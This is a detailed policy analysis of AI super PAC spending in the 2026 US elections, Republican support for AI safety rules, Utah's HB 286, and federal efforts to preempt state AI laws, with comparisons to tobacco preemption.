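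Most of the money in those totals came from crypto groups, which spent $170.5 million over the whole cycle. AI groups spent $79 million, about a third of it on the Manhattan primary. Of the money spent on losing campaigns, $64 million went to a failed second attempt to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. For AI groups alone, White's figures for the twelve races add up to roughly $7.6 million spent backing losers and $2.5 million backing winners. The ratio is similar, but the sums are far smaller and include spending by groups on both sides of the debate over regulation.

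The table lists every race among the twelve in which an AI group spent at least $500,000.

| Race | Main AI spending | Position | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million | For Darline Graham, Republican | Annie Andrews, Democrat |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $1 million | For Mike Rogers, Republican | Abdul El-Sayed, Democrat |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | For Susan Collins, Republican | Troy Jackson, Democrat |
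| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 (primary) | For Rhett Marques, Republican | Shomari Figures, Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 (primary) | For Laurie Buckhout, Republican | Don Davis, Democrat |
| | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Against Buckhout | |
| Colorado, 8th district | You Can Push Back, $977,000 (primary) | For Manny Rutinel, Democrat | Manny Rutinel, Democrat |
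| | Public First, $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans, Republican | |

(Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. Guardrails Alliance, backed by technology workers, wants stronger rules. The South Carolina figure is Stan's, and White's is about $4.1 million.)

The Democrat won all six races, so AI groups succeeded when they had helped the Democrat and failed when they had helped the Republican, whatever their position on regulation. Public First, for example, lost in Alabama and won in Colorado. The simplest explanation is that 2026 was a very good year for Democrats, and the results are weak evidence about the power of AI money or what voters think of AI safety laws. South Carolina is a partial exception because Andrews made AI an issue by calling her opponent "Data Center Darline", but her complaint was about data centres rather than catastrophic risk.

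The super PACs describe their record much more favourably. A Fairshake spokesman told a crypto newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White replied that its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. A group can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway.

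The AI networks have similar records. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and only one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost. Public First had won every race it entered except the one in Manhattan. After the November vote, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although Stan notes that most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost.

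### Whether legislators were deterred

During the campaign, Bores complained that the spending would discourage other legislators from trying to regulate AI. There is little sign of this so far. On the day he lost, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had defied the White House over an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state Senate. Fiefia had criticised AI super PACs throughout his campaign, and he told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that "the issues and my focus won't" change. Rutinel was already running for Congress in Colorado on a platform of AI regulation when Bores lost, and he went on to unseat a sitting congressman. Illinois passed a law similar to the RAISE Act in 2026, after Leading the Future's threat had become public.

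The threat has lost credibility. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. The article, *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, also quotes Calvin, who said the group had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as something politicians no longer feared. Calvin wants legislators to believe this, and Encode has reproduced the article on its website, but the reasoning is sound. The campaign showed that an attack could bring a candidate more than twice as much money in support, and Brown's return to the Senate weakened the example the approach relied on.

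Fiefia and Rutinel had made AI regulation part of their public identity before June, though, so they were the politicians least likely to be deterred. Deterrence is more likely among legislators who had not yet taken up the subject, but a first-term legislator in Ohio or Virginia who decides against sponsoring a safety bill won't announce it. Bores's allies also can't promise every sponsor $19 million. Kovacevich thinks a repeat of the Manhattan fight is unlikely, so the next sponsor who is attacked may have less help.

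The money may also be more frightening in state elections. Jenkins (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that super PACs on both sides were moving into these races by August. Campaigns for state legislatures usually cost a small fraction of what the Manhattan primary did, so a few hundred thousand dollars can overwhelm a candidate, and fewer national reporters would notice. States have passed the main AI safety laws, so a legislator's losing a state seat this way would hurt the movement more directly than Bores's loss did.

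A fall in the number of state AI safety bills in 2027 would not by itself prove that the campaign deterred legislators. They might introduce fewer because several large states already have such laws, or because they expect Congress to override them. The evidence for deterrence would be stronger if the same legislatures introduced more bills on data centres or children's use of chatbots, which are less likely to draw an attack from Leading the Future. If deterrence is the cause, the fall should also be steepest among legislators who plan to run for Congress, since they have the most to fear from a national super PAC, and smallest among those about to retire.

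Deterrence could also show up in the text of the bills. If sponsors began with the weaker requirements that Hochul and the industry eventually accepted in New York, Bores's defeat might have deterred them from asking for more, or they might equally have chosen to copy a law that had already passed. Interviews with sponsors and their staff could help show which explanation is right. The change would count as lasting only if it continued through the 2028 elections, and preferably after Leading the Future had stopped spending.

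The network is still active and finished the 2026 elections with just over $20 million left, enough for two more campaigns like the one against Bores.

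## Republican politicians who support AI safety rules

Leading the Future attacked Bores, a Democrat, in a Democratic primary. The governors of California, New York and Illinois, the states with the main AI safety laws, are Democrats too. A federal law would also need Republican support. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. If backlash silences the Republicans who argue for AI rules, it could block a federal law without repealing anything.

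### Why the messenger matters

Few voters have time to study a bill, so many follow their party's position, which political scientists call a party cue. Legislators do much the same when they vote on subjects they don't know well. A Republican who distrusts anything Gavin Newsom signs may listen to another Republican arguing for the same rules.

Researchers can test this by showing people the same policy with different endorsements. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes a 2016 experiment by Mullinix that did this, with 20 conditions covering two issues, one of them taxes. Some people saw no endorsement, some saw the parties' usual positions, and some saw those positions swapped. The swap is the most useful part because people who still side with their party are responding more to the endorsement than to the policy. Mullinix also varied how polarised the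 parties appeared and how much the issue mattered to the reader, since both could affect how much people rely on endorsements.

Something like the swap happened outside the laboratory when the presidency changed hands. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024 and February 2026 about whether the US government can regulate AI effectively. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in it fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. The large changes in AI over those two years don't easily explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. But Republican voters could trust Trump's government more and still want it to act on AI, because confidence in a regulator is different from support for a rule.

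### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a former sales manager at Google, joined the Utah House of Representatives in January 2025. His AI transparency bill, HB 286, resembled California's SB 53, a law on safety plans and incident reports, but also required child protection plans for popular chatbots. Fiefia argued for it by telling the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

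A Utah House committee recommended the bill by eight votes to none on January 27, 2026 (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On February 5 the full House "circled" it, which in Utah means putting a bill on hold without killing it. The dates come from PRIA's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).

By then White House officials were already pressing Fiefia in private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on February 15, reported that they had spent two weeks urging him to drop the bill, and that one official had said nothing he could do would satisfy them. On February 12 the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. The memo calls the bill "unfixable" and gives no legal objection or suggested amendment.

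The House never held a final vote. It sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on March 3 and struck out the enacting clause on March 6, which ended the matter for the year. (Some later accounts have the bill dying in the Senate, which it never reached.)

The bill's history shows that the House set HB 286 aside, or "circled" it, before the memo, so the memo can't explain the original delay, though the private pressure might. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) instead puts the memo a few days before the House set the bill aside. The memo could still explain why the delay became permanent. Legislators can revive a circled bill quickly, as the Utah Senate did in March when it circled another of Fiefia's bills and took it up again the next day. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported HB 286, said the memo had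 created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

Utah's leaders gave other reasons. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that the House speaker, Mike Schultz, said he understood the administration's concern about a state telling the federal government what to do on national security. Republican leaders also worried that laws on how companies develop AI would drive those companies abroad. Fiefia replied that his bill only asked companies to explain how they would keep people safe. The national security argument was never very clear, and Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, mentioned it too but didn't explain it when a reporter asked. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies pointed out in KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) that David Sacks had himself pushed to loosen controls on selling advanced chips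 to China.

HB 286 might have failed in the Senate anyway. Schultz supported Fiefia's second bill, on chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, and the memo did not mention it. PRIA (2026) records that this bill passed the House by 68 votes to 1 and then lost in the Senate by 12 to 15. But the legislature wasn't hostile to every AI bill, since the governor signed another Republican one, HB 276, that month. White House pressure probably kept HB 286 from getting a vote in the House, but it is much less certain that the bill would otherwise have become law.

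Fiefia's career survived the fight. In the June primary for the state Senate, he beat the Republican incumbent, Dan McCay, by 7,038 votes to 3,088, according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). By late November he was senator-elect.

Fiefia's victory by more than two to one, four months after the memo, suggests that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and still win. It is weaker evidence that voters reward support for AI rules. Fiefia said the subjects he heard about most were the cost of living, growth and protecting children online. In the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), McCay attributed his defeat to high prices and his own bill to subsidise professional hockey in Salt Lake City, while a consultant blamed McCay's attempt to change the state flag. Two other prominent Republican incumbents lost on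 the same night, one of them after helping to approve an unpopular data centre.

### Other Republican supporters

The table lists some of the Republicans who publicly supported safeguards on AI in 2025 and 2026. They wanted quite different things.

| Republican | What they supported | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Spencer Cox, governor of Utah | State rules to protect children from AI | Defended the states' role a week after the memo |
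| Ron DeSantis, governor of Florida | An "AI Bill of Rights" | The state House speaker refused to hold a vote |
| Thad Claggett, Ohio House | A ban on legal personhood for AI | Was still revising the bill in March 2026 |
| John Curtis, US senator from Utah | Federal safeguards and public hearings | Broke with Trump over them in September 2026 |
| Josh Hawley, US senator from Missouri | Mandatory federal testing of advanced models | Opposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies in 2026 |
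| Jay Obernolte, US House, California | Federal safety duties for large developers | Introduced a bill with a Democrat, Lori Trahan |
| Scott Franklin, Florida, and Erin Houchin, Indiana, US House | The June 2026 draft of Obernolte's proposals | Joined its release |

Of these supporters, DeSantis has come closest to going quiet. His bill passed the Florida Senate in March 2026, but Daniel Perez, the House speaker, said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws and would not take it up. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for DeSantis declined to discuss the bill's future. DeSantis must leave office in January 2027 anyway because of Florida's term limits. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, left Congress in January 2026, but after a falling-out with Trump over much more than AI.

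The memo also prompted some Republicans to speak up. On March 3, more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They were only about 1% of the country's Republican state legislators, but it takes some courage to complain publicly to a president of one's own party. Claggett, who signed, told Axios he would keep working on his Ohio bill and ask for the White House's views once the bill was ready. Fiefia signed a second letter in June, in which 203 state lawmakers from both parties opposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws.

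The June draft included that freeze, so Fiefia and Obernolte were on opposite sides even though both wanted safety rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, who praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed overriding the states. Republicans such as Obernolte are useful advocates for a federal law, but they would be little help to a Republican sponsoring a state bill in Utah or Florida.

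In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who asked the Justice Department about GovAI in 2024, has acknowledged that the two parties are holding talks on AI, though this doesn't commit him to any rule. Curtis went further in September, when he and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, said in a joint statement that there was "no clear partisan divide" on AI. KSL's *John Curtis breaks with Trump, calls for AI regulations* (2026) reports that John Thune, then the Republican majority leader, would not commit to a hearing or a bill.

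### What Republican voters want

Curtis and Blunt Rochester were roughly right about voters. The table compares a 2025 poll that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, with five polls from 2026. The 2026 polls are Vanderbilt University's, reported in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026); the Annenberg Public Policy Center's, with party figures from The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*; one in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*; the AI Policy Institute's, reported by the Star-Telegram; and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

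| Poll | Position people supported | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| Vanderbilt, March 2026 | Regulate AI | 56% | 61% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Put protecting the public interest first | 83% | 77% |
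| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A "formal review process" for advanced models | 76% | 64% |
| Navigator, October 2026 | More regulation of AI | 74% | 61% |

A majority of Republicans sided with regulation in every poll. Navigator leans left and the AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI rules, but the Fox News and Vanderbilt polls also found Republican majorities for regulation. The gap between the parties ranges from 24 points to slightly below zero, and the wording seems to explain much of that range. The largest gap came from Annenberg's question, which asked people to judge what the government had done. A Republican who wants stricter rules may not want to say that Trump's government has failed to provide them.

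These polls used different questions, so they can't show whether the gap has grown. An academic poll reported in December 2025 found the parties nearly identical on whether government should strictly regulate AI (Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). Navigator did repeat its own question, and total support for more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. Most wordings show a modest gap, but there is no good evidence that the White House's campaign against state laws widened it. Trust in the federal government as a regulator did clearly reverse.

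The parties also differ on what they would give up for safety. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of China in a September Politico poll. Opponents of safety rules can therefore appeal to many Republicans by arguing that the rules would put the American lead at risk, though perhaps not to enough of them to outweigh Republican support for regulation. In an April survey by Change Research, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it even when the question mentioned losing the lead to China.

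AI could still become a Democratic issue. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that voters trusted Democrats over Republicans to handle AI by 42% to 29%. The remaining 29% saw no difference or had no opinion, the largest such share for any of the seven issues in the poll. If those voters and the politicians who want their support come to see AI rules as a Democratic cause, a Republican who sponsors them will have a harder time than Fiefia had.

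### Loyalty, money and sincere objections

Republican officeholders have been more cautious than Republican voters about supporting AI safety rules. Loyalty to Trump explains part of this, especially among legislative leaders. Perez could stop a bill that his party's governor wanted and the state Senate had passed, because a speaker decides what reaches the floor. A few leaders who agree with the White House can therefore block bills even if most of their party's voters want them. Curtis has more freedom than most because he doesn't face voters again until 2030.

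AI super PAC spending in Utah does little to explain why the state House shelved HB 286. KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026) reports that two super PACs, Leading the Future and its rival Public First, put $1.3 million into the state's primaries, but those races were for Congress.

Sincere objections probably explain more of Republicans' reluctance to support AI safety rules than the backlash does. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed local officeholders in 2022 and 2023, before Trump returned to office and before Sacks made accusations of regulatory capture. Republican officials were already less supportive of AI regulation than Democratic ones, though the two groups had fairly similar views of AI's effects. The gap seemed to be narrowing, and by 2023 most of the Republicans supported government regulation.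 Some Republican reluctance therefore predates the backlash and would have existed without it.

Republican supporters of AI rules have lost some bills to backlash, but there is little evidence that many of them have stopped speaking out. Fiefia, Cox and Claggett kept arguing for their positions after the White House intervened, and Curtis joined them months later. DeSantis went silent, but that may be because he had lost the vote he needed. As with the attack on Bores, it is harder to tell whether the memo deterred politicians who had not yet taken a position.

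Fiefia has said HB 286 was "meant to start an important conversation". If he brings it back in 2027, he will have to persuade the Senate, which rejected his chatbot bill by three votes. The Senate will no longer include McCay or its president, Stuart Adams, who also lost his primary in June.

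## Federal attempts to block state AI laws

The White House memo had no legal force, so Fiefia can bring HB 286 back in 2027. If Congress barred states from regulating how companies develop AI, he couldn't pass the bill however many votes he had in Utah. This is called preemption. Valid federal law prevails over state law under the US Constitution, so one act of Congress can restrict all fifty states.

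A state that repeals a safety law can pass it again after the next election, but it can't undo a federal ban by itself. Unlike repeal, federal preemption can also block laws that nobody has written yet, including laws against dangers that nobody has noticed. A federal act that disabled SB 53 would in effect repeal it, and the act's ban on future state laws would be a further cost.

### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

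Some federal rules, such as the minimum wage, set a floor that states may exceed. Others set a ceiling, such as the rule that states can't require different wording for the health warnings on cigarette packets. Congress can also impose a moratorium, which stops states from acting but doesn't put a federal rule in place of theirs. It did this in 1998, when it barred new state taxes on internet access.

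Deadlines for reporting safety incidents show the difference. California's SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Suppose Congress acted, and any deadline it set was seven days, a hypothetical figure.

| Federal measure | Deadline in California | Deadline in New York | Could a state later require 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 7 days | 72 hours | Yes |
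| Ceiling | 7 days | 7 days | No |
| Moratorium | None | None | No |

A ceiling can therefore strengthen the rules in one state and weaken them in another. Its overall effect on safety depends on how strict the federal rule is and how long it stays adequate.

### The ten-year moratorium

The first serious attempt came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate but must concern federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants.

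Members of both parties opposed the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with more exemptions, then withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Senators liked state AI laws less than that vote suggests. Once Blackburn withdrew, the provision was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. House Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time as part of the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December for lack of support.

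### The executive order of December 2025

A few days later, Trump acted alone. On December 11 he signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order that objects to "50 different regulatory regimes". It says that state laws increasingly force companies to put ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate business beyond the state's borders. The order gives the federal government three main ways to pressure the states.

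The first is litigation. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The attorney general did so on January 9, 2026, in a one-page memo to staff, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). (The department announced another AI task force in November 2026, but Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes that one as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.)

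The government can also withhold money. The order directed the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a broadband programme that TechInformed puts at $42.45 billion. This applies only to "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building the networks. Other agencies were to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that had no such law or signed a binding agreement not to enforce theirs. Such an agreement could suspend a law without action by a court or legislature. The published order was slightly milder than a draft that leaked in November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025).

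Finally, the president's advisers were to write a legislative recommendation for Congress. They could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, on most aspects of data centres or on how states buy and use AI themselves. These exemptions apply only to the recommendation, so they don't bind the task force or protect a state's grants. The White House still opposed HB 286, which required child protection plans.

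The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of state AI laws it considers onerous by March 11, 2026. The broadband restriction applies to states with laws on that list, and the Federal Communications Commission doesn't have to consider a national disclosure standard until 90 days after the list comes out. A late list would therefore delay both. It is unclear whether any state has lost money over an AI law.

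### What an order can do to a state law

An executive order can't void a state law. The president can direct federal agencies, but only Congress, an agency using power that Congress gave it, or a court can displace a state law. The order reflects this limit by directing government lawyers to go to court and calling for a statute from Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that has contested each federal move since the order, goes further and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)).

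The task force's legal arguments also look weak against a law like SB 53. One is that state laws conflict with existing federal regulations, but there are hardly any federal rules on catastrophic AI risk. Another is that a state may not regulate commerce in other states. The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how pigs must be kept if their meat is sold in California, even if they are raised in another state. A free speech challenge might do better, because SB 53 requires companies to publish information.

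The department's first case was about discrimination, not catastrophic risk. Colorado's SB 205, passed in 2024, required companies to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It was the only state law the executive order singled out. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the suit on April 24. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while permitting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

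This may not have been the task force's work. The department's announcement quotes the heads of its Civil Rights and Civil Divisions but doesn't mention the task force, and the department did not respond when Axios asked about the connection.

The court never decided who was right. On April 27, at the request of both Colorado and xAI, a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on the injunction xAI planned to seek. Legislators then replaced the law. The new version passed 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, LawFuel reports, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. According to *Colorado AI law in flux*, an analysis by the law firm McDermott, companies no longer have to assess their systems for discrimination or prevent it. They mainly have to tell people when AI plays a part in an important decision, explain bad outcomes and offer a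 human review.

The lawsuit probably hastened a change that most of Colorado's politicians already wanted. Legislators replaced the state's AI law less than three weeks after federal lawyers got involved, but they had already postponed it from February to June 2026. In the autumn of 2025, probably before Trump signed his order, Polis had convened the group that recommended the replacement. In the joint request to pause the case, which StateScoop quotes, the attorney general said he would hold off because legislators might replace the law. But reform had failed in two earlier legislative sessions and a special session, as the National Law Review points out, and this time it took a fortnight.

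Judges have said little about the substance of other state AI laws. The closest test in 2026 was another suit by xAI, without the Justice Department, against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images of real people. A federal judge refused to suspend the ban in September, mainly because the company had waited about three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The company has appealed. The ruling shows that a late challenge may fail, but it does not settle whether other states' laws are constitutional.

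### Whether the threat deterred anyone

A threat with little legal force can still deter legislators who don't want to spend a session on a law that invites a federal lawsuit. The best example is Utah, where Republican leaders cited the administration's objections when HB 286 stalled. In Florida, the House speaker gave his agreement with the White House as a reason not to take up DeSantis's bill. But both legislatures are Republican and the pressure came from a president of their own party, so they might have responded the same way to an informal request if Trump had never signed an order.

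The states with the main AI safety laws did not back down. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. She had weakened the bill, but she presented California's law as the model for the changes, and companies had lobbied her for months. Illinois passed its own law in 2026. By June states were "increasingly" regulating AI despite Trump's warning, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). California also seemed unafraid of provoking Washington. In November its attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)).

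The order seems to have deterred Republican legislatures somewhat and Democratic ones very little. Deterring Republican states is especially harmful to AI safety because a federal law needs Republican votes, and members of Congress from a Republican state with its own safety law would have a reason to defend such laws.

### Bills that offer something in return

Unlike the moratorium, the congressional proposals of 2026 would have created a federal safety rule. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft on June 4. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so the federal penalty could have been far larger for a company that stayed out of compliance for months.

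In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models, though not their use, for three years. The ban covered both writing and enforcing such laws, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call reports that an explanatory document from Trahan's office listed some of the state provisions that would be preempted, including California's requirement that developers summarise their training data and part of its law on marking AI-generated content. The document said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version. The draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

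Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the existing minimum requirements into a maximum. His group had already begun advertising against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced part of it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. *ICYMI*, from Lori Trahan's office, says the bill now preempts state law only on the catastrophic risks it covers, leaving states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. That change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group, which called the bill "the best proposal (so far)". Trahan's office was advertising the endorsement, but it carries more weight because Public Knowledge had opposed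 the June draft.

However, the bill would still override much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, because they address catastrophic risk. The narrower clause would spare most other state AI laws, so it helps the people most concerned about AI safety the least. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, so if courts read the preemption clause broadly, employees of AI companies could end up with less protection than they have now.

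Senators were discussing a stricter bargain by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, about requiring developers to design advanced models to prevent catastrophe. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. In return, the bill would override state AI laws. The design requirement resembles the duty of care in the vetoed SB 1047, and no state has the power to block releases. Supporters of safety rules might reasonably give up SB 53 for that requirement and a federal blocking power, but they could not judge the offer without a text, and the senators had published none by mid-September. The talks had produced no law by December.

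In November Trahan proposed revising the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep stronger laws. The act would then set a minimum standard instead of a maximum, which would answer Carson's objection but remove the main thing the bill offered to companies and many Republicans. It is unclear whether Obernolte or the industry would accept a national rule that New York could exceed.

| Attempt | State laws affected | Federal safety rule | Position in December 2026 |
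|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws on AI, for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | None | In force |
| June 2026 draft | Laws on developing models, for three years | Safety frameworks | Sponsors replaced it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on the catastrophic risks it covers | Frameworks, audits and incident reports | Not passed; Trahan wants a floor |
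| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws, exact scope unknown | Duty of care and power to block releases | Not passed |

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which makes a moratorium less likely, but they may still have to offer some preemption to get Trump's signature. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), published on December 7, argues that the elections won't end the mixture of state laws but could bring a national standard.

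### The case for one national rule

The fixed costs of compliance are hardest on small companies, and fifty sets of rules could multiply them. If each state's requirements cost $100,000 to meet, a company with $10 million in revenue that sold in all fifty states would pay $5 million, or half its revenue. This argument is sound for laws like Colorado's, which applied to ordinary businesses that used AI to choose employees or borrowers.

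It applies much less to the frontier laws. They exempt small developers from their heaviest duties, and New York copied California's revenue threshold, so states have achieved some uniformity on their own. A company can also usually comply with two different deadlines by meeting the earlier one. A real conflict would exist if one state required something another prohibited, but nobody has shown that the three safety laws do this.

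Catastrophic risk is a better argument for a national rule. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon in Ohio, the developer's compliance with California law does not help Ohioans. Testing for such dangers can require classified information and specialists that CAISI has and a state agency probably lacks. It is also odd for Californians alone to decide what everyone else may use. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backs the FRONTIER Act, argued for clear national standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

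None of this requires a ceiling, since a strong federal floor would protect Ohio too. The best argument for a ceiling is political, because Congress may not pass a federal law without one. Accepting a ceiling could be worthwhile if the federal rule is strict and an agency can update it, but it would be a mistake if Congress passed a modest transparency law, AI changed quickly, and states were then barred from closing a known gap.

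### Whether AI safety laws caused the campaign

The House passed its moratorium four months before Newsom signed SB 53 and seven months before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, so it can't have been a backlash against either becoming law. SB 1047 may have alarmed companies enough to make them turn to Washington, but state legislators had also introduced hundreds of bills on deepfakes, hiring, chatbots and other subjects. OpenAI complained about the number of bills when it asked the White House for relief in March 2025. The one state law Trump named in his order was Colorado's.

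Other industries also seek federal laws that override state ones, without any dispute over AI safety. In 2003 Congress passed a junk email law that displaced a much stricter California law two weeks before the state law was due to take effect. After California passed a data privacy law in 2018, technology companies began asking Congress for a national law that would override it. Companies that sell nationally nearly always prefer a single rule. Anthropic supported SB 53 but said it would have preferred a federal standard.

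So the industry would very probably have sought preemption even without a backlash. Backlash better explains why the early attempts offered no federal rule in return and why the White House opposed a single Utah bill, HB 286. A company that only wanted uniform rules would have had little reason to prefer ten years without any, and HB 286 resembled a California law that the largest developers already had to obey. Even in these cases, much of the hostility was toward state regulation of AI in general, and the AI safety movement was only one of its targets.

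### Tobacco and the life of a preemption clause

No AI preemption statute exists yet, so the only evidence on how long one would last comes from other fields, of which tobacco is the best documented. In the 1980s, American towns and counties began to restrict smoking in restaurants and workplaces. Tobacco companies found it hard to fight these rules in thousands of towns and much easier to fight them in state capitals, where they had lobbyists. They supported weak state laws that also barred local governments from passing stricter ones, and health groups sometimes accepted this to get a state law.

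By the end of 1998, about 30 states had barred stricter local tobacco rules of some kind, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC later found that the number of states barring stricter local rules on smoking in government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants fell from 19 at the end of 2004 to 12 at the end of 2009. In South Carolina, the change came from a court, which ruled in 2008 that state law did not prevent cities from banning smoking.

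If each clause has the same chance of surviving every year, a fall from 19 to 12 over five years means about 91% survived annually. At that rate, the remaining clauses would last about another eleven years on average. This was a good period for repeal, because public opinion had turned strongly against smoking indoors. Over the whole decade to 2010, the CDC found no progress in reducing the number of states that barred local rules on tobacco advertising or on sales to young people.

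The wait was long in some states. Illinois barred new local smoking rules in its 1990 clean air law and gave the power back in 2006. Chicago had a ban ready within weeks, and the state banned smoking in indoor public places two years later, which suggests that the clause had been delaying restrictions. Florida's legislature took the power away from local governments in 1985. Voters banned smoking in most indoor workplaces in 2002, but cities could not restrict it on their beaches until 2022.

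These clauses were easier to remove than a federal one would be. A state needed a majority in its own legislature, while repealing an act of Congress usually takes the House, 60 senators and the president. The June draft would have expired after three years without a repeal, but Congress could have extended it, as it did with the ban on internet access taxes. Congress passed that ban in 1998 for three years, kept extending it, and made it permanent in 2016.

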